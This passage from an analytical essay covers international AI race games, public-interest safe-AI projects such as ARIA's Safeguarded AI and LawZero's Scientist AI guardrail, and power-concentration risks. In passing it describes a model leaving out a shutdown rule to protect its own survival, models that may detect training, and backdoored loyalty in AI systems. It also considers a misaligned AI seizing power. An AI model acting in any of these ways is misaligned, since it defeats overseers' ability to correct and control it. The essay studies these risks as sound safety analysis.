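|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe design | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
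| It chooses mainstream, its rival safe | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Both choose mainstream | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| It chooses safe, its rival mainstream | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Type of game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In a *deadlock*, both states would rather race than both use safe AI, so they have no bargain to make. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, both would be better off if both used safe AI, but each gains by switching to mainstream AI whatever the other does. A treaty can help here only if it punishes a state that switches.

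The *stag hunt* is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. In the last column, a state does best by choosing safe design if its rival does too (0.66 against 0.51), and by racing if its rival races (0.28 against 0.08). Both outcomes are stable, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

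Dalrymple thought people currently expected safe design to take 30 years and provide 3% of mainstream value in the meantime, which makes the game between states a deadlock. A successful programme would persuade them that 13 years and 6% were achievable, and he hoped the true figures would be about 10 years and 20%. Either pair of figures would make the game a stag hunt. The programme would therefore change the game mainly by changing what governments believe they would give up by waiting.

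He summarised the target as a delay of under 15 years with more than 5% of the value. His formulas are slightly stricter, requiring a delay of about 14 years or less when the interim value is exactly 5%. Even safe design with no interim value would be enough if the delay were under about 13 years.

### How dangerous do leaders have to think mainstream AI is?

All these results assume a 50% accident risk, which many leaders would reject. A simplified version of the model, which is not in the thesis, shows how much depends on this figure. Suppose a state that abandons safe design is certain to win, so it gets the full value of 1 unless there is an accident. Suppose also that safe design has a 2% accident risk. If leaders believe the accident risk of mainstream AI is p, mutual safety is stable when

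0.98 × K ≥ 1 − p

For a delay of 13 years at 6%, K is about 0.54. Mutual safety is then worth 0.53, so leaders must believe p is at least 47%. The table gives this minimum for all three of Dalrymple's cases and shows how it changes with the other assumptions.

| Delay and interim value | Basic case | 1% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 10% accident risk under safe design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
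| 30 years at 3% | 77% | 27% | 92% | 79% |
| 13 years at 6% | 47% | 13% | 67% | 52% |
| 10 years at 20% | 34% | 9% | 50% | 39% |

The thesis's complete formulas give 77%, 47% and 33%, so the simplification makes almost no difference.

The discount rate matters far more than the exact safety of the safe system. A government that cares about its citizens in fifty years nearly as much as its citizens today might accept a ten-year delay to avoid a 9% risk of disaster. One that thinks mainly about the next election might demand much stronger evidence. Shortening the delay also helps more than making the safe system more profitable. With a 30-year delay and an interim value of 3%, a state must believe the risk of disaster is at least 77% to accept the delay. Cutting the delay to 10 years lowers that threshold to about 41%, while raising the interim value to 20% lowers it only to 64%.

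This is fairly favourable to a less capable stabilizing system, which can be acceptable despite poor commercial performance if it ends the danger quickly. But it counts against a plan that only manages the danger indefinitely. In the model, most of the value of safe design comes after the acute risk period ends, and weak systems that inspect data centres or repair software might never end that period.

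### How much trust does the bargain need?

Even leaders who think mutual safety is best may refuse to go first. Let q be the probability that the rival chooses safe design. In Dalrymple's hopeful case, safe design is worth 0.66q + 0.08(1 − q), while racing is worth 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 57%, so a state that thinks its rival is less likely than this to choose safe design should race.

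For a delay of 13 years at 6%, the gain from mutual safety is so small (0.53 against 0.50) that each state would need to be about 87% confident that the other will also choose the safe path. A programme that convinced both governments of exactly these figures would make cooperation possible in theory but very fragile, because few rivals would be that sure of each other without a way to verify the other's choice.

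Sharing the benefits would reduce the need for trust. If the loser of an open race kept half of the winner's gains instead of a tenth, the confidence needed in the hopeful case would fall from 57% to 41%, because betrayal would hurt less. But the formulas assume that losing the race is always better than an accident. Leaders who consider a hostile power's victory as bad as an accident would need more confidence.

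### When one state is ahead

The thesis gives both states an even chance in an open race, but one state usually leads. Suppose the leader expects to win 90% of the time if both race, and nothing else in the hopeful case changes. It would need to be more than 70% confident that its rival would cooperate to choose safe design itself. A rival with a 10% chance of winning would need less than 10% confidence, because it has little to lose by cooperating. A leader may therefore be harder to persuade than a state that is far behind.

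A state that is slightly behind its rival could be more dangerous than one that is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly close, it may take the risk because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger to both states falls if the weaker one catches up.

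In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster but riskier. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants in an experiment have much less at stake than governments, but their behaviour suggests that a stabilization plan could provoke a rival state if it locks in the other's lead.

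One solution is a pact, studied in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the weaker state stays out of the race for one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side would lose something valuable by breaking it. When the rewards for winning the race are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small. A coalition could offer access to its stabilizing system as part of the exchange, provided that the system's methods wouldn't also help the recipient build mainstream AI.

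Safety research that only partly succeeds can make the race more dangerous. Suppose a state uses a modest AI system with a 1% accident risk because a more powerful one would have a 20% risk. If researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 8%, the state may decide to use that system instead, and its accident risk would rise from 1% to 8%. Stafford and his co-authors call this *risk compensation*. Further research that reduced the powerful system's risk to 0.5% would make everyone safer than they were at the start.

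### When leaders disagree about the danger

Dalrymple's two players use the same estimate of accident risk, but real governments may not. Suppose one government believes that mainstream AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster and the other believes the chance is 10%. In the simplified model with a delay of 10 years at 20%, the second government expects 0.90 from racing and 0.66 from mutual safety, so it races. The first government knows this and must either race too or almost certainly lose. Under the thesis's complete formulas, it would choose the safe path only if it believed the risk was above about 93%.

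If both states believe the risk of an accident is very low, they may have no common interest at all. In the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author points out that the game can then become a deadlock if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. In Dalrymple's model with a delay of 13 years at 6%, this happens when both states put the accident risk below about 3%. An inspector would not help, since each state would prefer racing even to an agreement it trusted completely.

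States may also misjudge each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compared races in which states know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's. When states learn about their rivals' capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less. Others discover that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

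This gives the designers of a verification system a reason to limit what it reports, besides protecting secrets. If the system reports only that a state has obeyed a training limit, the state's rival doesn't learn how close the race is. But too much secrecy is also a problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

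### Cheating

In the thesis's model, a state chooses once, so it can't promise safe design and secretly build something else. Such cheating would benefit a state that trusts its rival in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. In the middle column of the payoff table, mutual safety is worth 0.38 and successful cheating 0.49. If detection leads to an open race worth 0.28, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a little over a 50% chance of detecting it. They also have to detect it before the cheating state gains a lead.

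If the penalty for cheating were harsher, less reliable inspections would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies a race in which developers caught ignoring safety get no benefit because nobody adopts their products. If states caught cheating also got nothing, a detection chance of about 23% would be enough in the same example. But this penalty suits companies that depend on customers. A state that has secretly built a powerful military AI can use it without customers, so other states would need a different way to take away its gains.

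### More than two players

Other countries and companies could also race. In Dalrymple's hopeful case, a state should choose safe design if it is at least 57% confident that nobody will defect. Suppose five others could race, and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing safe design. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is barely enough. With a sixth, it falls to 53%, and by that threshold the state should race, even though each rival is still 90% likely to choose safe design.

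*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which any number of competitors race to build AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, but this encourages the others to do the same.

A treaty like MIRI's draft, led by the two strongest states, could reduce this problem by keeping chips from smaller competitors. Each leader would then mainly have to trust the other. Countries outside the treaty would still suffer from an accident and might get few of the benefits, so they have reason to want a say.

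### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

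The two governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the telegraph link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and points out that both Cold War powers knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report such events.

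Neither the US nor China was ready to do this. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AISI. China's government has more power over its companies but divides responsibility among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Lee and Hedlin expect that binding agreements each side can verify will take a long time.

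Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced that both leaders had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

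An incident channel could still be useful. If an escaped AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation from Washington might prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack. Repeated honest reports could also build some of the confidence states need to cooperate in a stag hunt. But while the channel and the military agreement reduce the danger that an accident starts a war, neither requires a state to build less capable AI or to build it more slowly.

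The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the agreement would not affect competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. This approach is nearly the opposite of the pact Stafford and Trager studied, in which the leader shares knowledge to persuade its rival to hold back.

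Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the relationship might not support much more than the September results. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that this position is dangerous if the two countries are hostile enough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

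### Countries that want binding rules

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

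A stabilizing system that verifies agreements would fit well within such an institution. But the Call is not binding, does not define the thresholds, and would not create the institution by itself. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. The Tribune explains that India has argued against using governance to preserve the current capability gap between countries. States in that position might be more willing to accept limits if they also got access to safe AI.

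The American government has objections besides the fear that China would cheat. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, which he called "almost completely good" despite "some bad elements". A government that holds this view probably puts the accident risk well below the 34% that even the most favourable of Dalrymple's cases requires. Better verification can reassure only leaders who want a safer path but doubt their rivals. Evidence about the danger, or a shorter delay, would matter more to leaders who see little reason to take that path.

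## Who would build such a system outside the market?

Even if governments preferred a slower path, somebody would have to build the safe system with little prospect of selling it. Britain has tried to fund such work through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which looks for research that is unlikely to happen without its money. ARIA gave Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million, and he planned to spend almost a third of it on a single secure laboratory. ARIA cancelled the laboratory in November 2025, before choosing anyone to run it.

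### The original plan

Dalrymple designed the programme in 2024 to answer three objections. Sceptics said that nobody could define safety mathematically for the real world, so he funded tools for describing systems such as power grids and checking proofs about them. They also said that an AI trained to meet such a definition would perform too badly to compete, so he wanted a machine-learning team to train a controller for a complex simulated system and show that it beat unproven controllers on both performance and resilience. The third objection was that companies might still ignore proven systems and buy ordinary AI, so the programme was to persuade at least one organisation to use a proven system in its real operations.

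Dalrymple always intended some of the work to reach the market. He wanted a demonstration in a field where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds, such as clinical trials or mobile networks. Public money would fund research that companies were neglecting, and paying customers would come later. He hoped the same technology would eventually defend people against rogue AI.

The £18 million for machine learning was for one organisation. The June 2025 call for proposals from Dalrymple and his team describes a "secure production facility" that would keep frontier AI contained and use it to make narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. A vaccine laboratory similarly handles a dangerous virus but releases only the vaccine.

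The organisation had to be a British non-profit. Companies and universities could not run the laboratory directly, because ARIA did not expect their governance and security to be good enough. They could, however, set up a separate non-profit with its own board. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They also had to explain how they would keep the technology from passing to a successor or licensee with different aims. Staff would guard the models' parameters and most of their ideas about algorithms, and ARIA expected them to protect most inventions as trade secrets instead of patents.

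### Why ARIA cancelled the laboratory

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. The laboratory was supposed to develop AI that could model real systems and find proofs about them. He now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of these abilities "by default", and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

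Nora Ammann, who later took over as director, gave a second reason in her May 2026 thesis. She wrote that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan depended on this because a gatekeeper only restrains AI whose owner chooses to use one. She therefore shifted the programme towards making society more resilient, which is useful even if other countries and companies deploy AI without gatekeepers.

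These reasons have different implications for a stabilizing system. If frontier models can find the proofs, a public body can concentrate on the checker and the tools, which makes the system cheaper. But without an agreement to use gatekeepers, most of the danger remains even if a gatekeeper is cheap and reliable.

ARIA gave a related reason for also redirecting the strand on practical applications. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this was false. A power company can put a gatekeeper around its own AI, but this won't stop an attacker who uses a similar model without one. So ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for uses such as power grids and moved the money towards cybersecurity.

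The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is secure. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall with a proof of its security, which could protect the connections between power stations or water systems and their control rooms. Many of these connections once ran on private wires and now use the internet. In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling competition in which teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles and a separate team attacks it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain its tools afterwards.

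The new plan is also much more open than the old one. ARIA will publish the tools, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to train their next models, because it is harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a few tests. Better proof-writing would help defenders, but it could also make commercial models better at reasoning in general. The programme may therefore help to advance the commercial frontier, although it began as an alternative to it.

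The cancellation is only weak evidence that a public laboratory can't build a useful safe system, because ARIA never chose a team and no experiment failed. It is stronger evidence that such a laboratory can become outdated before it opens. ARIA published the first thesis in February 2024 and planned to start the laboratory's work in early 2026. In between, commercial models improved enough to change its director's mind about what the laboratory was for.

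Dalrymple's decision also depended on a forecast. Commercial models may learn to find the necessary proofs, but a public body needs continued access to them and some confidence that they will follow instructions. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, governments may wish they had their own secure laboratory.

### LawZero and an AI without goals

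Bengio's LawZero is now the largest of these public-interest efforts. When he launched it in Montreal in June 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Its main project, *Scientist AI*, is meant to predict what will happen without trying to influence it, just as a weather forecaster can predict a storm without wanting one. According to LawZero's *Research* page, an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. The laboratory wants to build a highly intelligent system while limiting its goals and its means to act.

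*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might train such a system. They would first rewrite its training data, a step called *contextualization*. An ordinary language model that reads "this medicine is safe" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead read that a certain company claimed in a 2019 advertisement that the medicine was safe, and would separately assign a probability to the medicine being safe. The aim is for the system to treat people's goals and lies as facts to explain instead of behaviour to copy.

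The training would then reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data. It would never reward an answer for its effect on the people who receive it, a property that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Chatbot developers, by contrast, often train a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to flatter them.

Scientist AI's first job would be as a *guardrail* that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. It would estimate the probability of some harm if the action goes ahead (p) and if it doesn't (q). The guardrail blocks the action when

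ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose α is 1. An action that raises the risk from 1% to 5% scores about 1.65, so the guardrail blocks it. One that raises the risk from 10% to 20% scores only 0.81 and goes ahead, even though it adds more risk. Operators would therefore need a lower threshold in situations that are already dangerous.

The paper's central result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. To let a planned catastrophe through, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if one shared flaw in training had a 1% chance of causing all of them, the total chance would be at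 least 1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training favours coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues think this assumption is plausible because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

They leave several problems open. They state what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide a finished method. Their proof doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute. The predictor can also only recognise dangers that its data gives some reason to expect.

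The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. In one experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal signals of ordinary open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that the models could easily identify the affected sentence. This suggests that a model might detect when it is in training, which would make its behaviour during training less informative. The experiment didn't test whether a predictor without goals is possible. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

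LawZero has much more money than it did at its launch. A later grant raised its total funding to over $35 million, and in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources. In February, Canada and Germany had identified its work as an area for possible cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would provide up to C$300 million. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

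LawZero says it is a non-profit so that market and government pressures don't compromise safety, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But most of its funding will now come from these two governments, which creates a problem for its independence because they have other aims as well. Their ministers spoke of good jobs, national control over technology and helping industry to compete. These aims are compatible with safety if the guardrail sells well. If Scientist AI turns out to be safe but slow and unprofitable, ministers may be less willing to keep paying for it.

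Bengio also says, in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the AI it monitors, so he is not planning to build a weak system. He wanted LawZero to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models. The grant from Canada and Germany is a step towards this, but it probably will not cover the larger version.

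### Larger public projects

Governments could copy existing institutions for sharing expensive technology, such as CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. In an AI version, the member states would jointly own the laboratory, buy its chips and hire its permanent staff, and university researchers would work there temporarily. CERN publishes its results, but an AI laboratory would have to keep some of its models secret. The laboratory could develop a safe system without needing to make a profit, but it would have no power over companies that built dangerous ones.

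Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a way around this in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would forbid anyone else in the world from doing so. MAGIC's models could be slow and expensive because they would have no legal rivals. But the members would need monitoring at least as thorough as in MIRI's treaty, and they would have to make an attractive offer to researchers whose companies could no longer do this work.

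Another possible model is Intelsat, which a group of countries created in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. Members had votes roughly in proportion to the money they invested. Comsat, a private American company, held a majority at first and managed the network, while other companies built the satellites. In an AI version, the United States could keep the largest share, its allies could provide money and data-centre sites, and AI companies could build the models under contract. American leaders might find this easier to accept than an equal partnership. But China would have little reason to trust such an enterprise, so it would be better suited to defending its members than to verifying an agreement between rivals.

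The United States could also act alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the government brought AGI development under its direct control. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the supply of important materials and facilities. The government might use these powers to take over so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. It wouldn't have to nationalise any companies, but it is disputed whether it could take over the capacity without approval from Congress or the courts.

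Such a project would not automatically be a stabilizing one. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that its main goal would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, which could lead to the same haste as commercial competition. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. Instead, she recommends ways to keep it able to stop:

- Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list.
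- Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and work could move to the next stage only after the team had made a positive case that it was safe.
- Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to reject new training runs or wider permissions for an AI system.
- One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and a different team would manage it, so nobody would be judging their own work.

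Warnings would also have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. But a fast warning only helps if the people who receive it are willing to stop, and they would be under great pressure to continue if they thought China was close behind. The project's leaders might also be tempted to abuse so much power.

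Smaller countries have less to spend but may be more acceptable as neutral hosts. Canada has LawZero, and Switzerland is developing a public AI project. A Canadian or Swiss inspection system would still need approval from the United States and China, but neither power would be handing its secrets to its main rival.

| Design | Owner | Compute and staff | Relation to commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
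| CERN-like laboratory | Member states | Its own data centres, permanent staff and visiting researchers | Develops an alternative but can't restrict them |
| MAGIC | Member states | Chips and researchers that companies could no longer use for frontier AI | Replaces them at the frontier |
| Intelsat-like enterprise | Members, in proportion to their investment | Members' money and sites, with companies as contractors | Commissions them |
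| US national project | The American government | Companies' data centres and staff, by contract or compulsion | Takes them over or prevents new ones |
| LawZero | A non-profit | Chips paid for by governments, donated computing and a small team | Monitors them |

### What public money can buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about $83 million an hour. The table shows how long they would take to spend each smaller project's budget, converted at $1.33 to the pound and 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar. The table also includes Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up whose first major funding round Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

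| Project | Funding | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's cancelled laboratory | £18 million | 17 minutes |
| All of Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 57 minutes |
| LawZero's grant from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | 2.6 hours |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | $1.03 billion | 12.4 hours |

The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage somewhat. The companies' investments include data centres that will serve customers for years, and some of this capacity is not used to develop new models. A public project that only checks proofs or compares chip records would need a tiny fraction of that capacity.

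As a rough estimate, if LawZero spent half of the grant on H100 chips at $30,000 each and the rest on staff, buildings and electricity, it would have about 3,650 chips. At the speed assumed in MIRI's treaty, they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 13 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten months. American companies had to report runs of that size to the government under a 2023 order that has since been revoked. The chips would be enough for serious research and probably for a capable specialised system, but not for keeping up with companies that can train much larger models and replace them several times a year.

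A public project to match the strongest attackers would therefore cost far more than any government has offered so far. Several countries would have to invest about $181 billion a year between them to match the average of the four companies. The American national project could avoid much of this expense by using computing capacity that companies have already built, which no middle power can do.

### Building on commercial models

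The cheapest way to build such a system is to start with a model that somebody else has trained. Dalrymple always planned for Safeguarded AI to adapt commercial frontier models to describe real systems, find proofs and train controllers. He wanted to limit the models that helped write the descriptions and safety rules to roughly human-level ability, so that people could review their work, but allow the models that searched for proofs to be far more capable.

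The proof checker would catch false proofs but not gaps in the safety rules. For example, a commercial model that had learned to favour its own survival might leave out a rule letting operators switch it off. Using two models from different companies might reveal some omissions, unless both had learned the same tendency from similar data.

Retraining an open-weight model gives the public body more control, since the original developer can't withdraw it or change it without notice. But retraining may not remove everything the model learned before. This is a particular problem for LawZero. Bengio planned to use open-source models to train the first version of Scientist AI, yet he and his colleagues blame the goals of today's AI on the way companies train it. In their safety argument, they assume that dangerous predictors are rare before training begins. This may be false if developers start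 with a model that has already learned to imitate and please people. LawZero could avoid the problem by training a model from scratch on rewritten data, but that would cost much more.

If a public project can't check a commercial model's results itself, it has to either find and remove faults that the model's developers may have missed or pay for a new model.

### Would a public project make companies more careful?

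A safe public system might also influence private developers. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AGI, in which money spent on speed can't be spent on safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that each company in the model spends a smaller share on safety when there are more competitors. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win.

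Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that one company can slow the whole race if its rivals believe its promise to be careful. The rivals are then less afraid of losing and can spend more on safety themselves. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect and also offer a safer way to develop the technology. The researchers also found that restricting resources such as compute can backfire when there are only a few companies, because a company with more resources may spend some of the extra on safety. They suggest governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

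This is a better argument for a large public project than for a small one. Companies have no reason to slow down for a laboratory that has no chance of reaching AGI, so LawZero, with its present budget, would probably do little to slow them. A project large enough to matter would also be another competitor, and in the model more competitors make the race more dangerous. The government might avoid this by taking over an existing project instead of starting a new one. In either case, companies would have to believe that the project would stay cautious even if it fell behind, which would be hard to believe of an American project meant to beat China.

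## Who would control the system, and could its use be legitimate?

Whoever pays for a stabilizing system can also decide how to use it. A tool that finds hidden chips in a warehouse could also find an opposition party's servers, and one that shuts down dangerous AI projects could shut down harmless ones whose owners the government dislikes. Solving alignment doesn't prevent this misuse, because a system that does exactly what its operators tell it to do will also follow their harmful instructions.

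The problem is more serious the more the system can do by itself. A program that compares shipping records produces a list of addresses, and police officers, judges and technicians still have to act on it. A system that could disable any data centre in the world would give its owner power over every country that relies on one. Limited ability is therefore an advantage, because other people have less to fear from the system and more chances to refuse to cooperate with it.

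### How rivals might react to the plan

Critch objects to pivotal acts because planning one would cause problems years before anyone carried it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threaten them. Such an institution would need staff who could tolerate its hostility to the rest of the world. Other organisations would stop cooperating with it, and as it grew, its members would start to distrust colleagues with more ordinary opinions. If it obtained a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves.

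Competitors would probably learn of the plan from departing staff. Critch expects them to take more risks to get AGI first, partly because they would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They might also attack, even before the system had been built. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion if a rival's AI destroyed its data centres, and could prevent this by spending $10 billion to sabotage the rival now. On financial grounds alone, sabotage would be worthwhile if the company thought its data centres were more than 10% likely to be destroyed otherwise.

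Critch agrees that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first safe project must therefore stop the others itself. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who can then help regulate the technology. He even wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning to do it themselves.

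One commenter replied that there is little use in calling this the UN's job if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Another argued that the problems Critch describes don't settle whether aiming for a unilateral act would be worthwhile overall. Critch predicts these problems but gives no example of an institution that suffered them. Governments have become more interested in AI since 2022, so persuasion looks less hopeless, but neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its own AI development.

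A government's legal authority answers part of Critch's objection at home, but other countries would see its plan much as a competitor sees a laboratory's plan. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. By this reasoning, a coalition with a weak stabilizing system needs a lot of political support, and threatening outsiders is a poor way to get it.

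### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a modern state needs many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and they may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A stabilizing system would make this easier if it took over the work of police and inspectors. The system would add little to this risk if a judge still had to approve each search and people still had to carry it out. Involving people slows enforcement, but it keeps the chance that somebody will refuse an illegal order.

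Conspirators could also hide a loyalty to themselves in a system that appears to serve everyone. An engineer might plant it as a backdoor, and the system could pass that loyalty on to later systems it helps build. A stabilizing system would be an attractive target because many institutions would install it. If it repaired software for every ministry and army base in a coalition, one corrupted update could give the conspirators access to all of them. Owners could block many such updates by requiring a proof with each repair and checking it on their own machines.

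A small group might have exclusive access to an AI that is very good at hacking, military planning or weapons design. Company executives could have such a system for months before outsiders knew about it. Enforced limits on training would make this less likely, but a coalition that exempted its own AI from the limits would let its own leaders gain the same exclusive access. MAGIC, the proposed consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, would create this risk on the largest scale.

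A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily have people control those systems at the same time. A misaligned AI might then take power for itself. If the commenter is right, safeguards against human abuse also protect against the kind of catastrophe a stabilizing system is meant to prevent.

### Competition can concentrate power too

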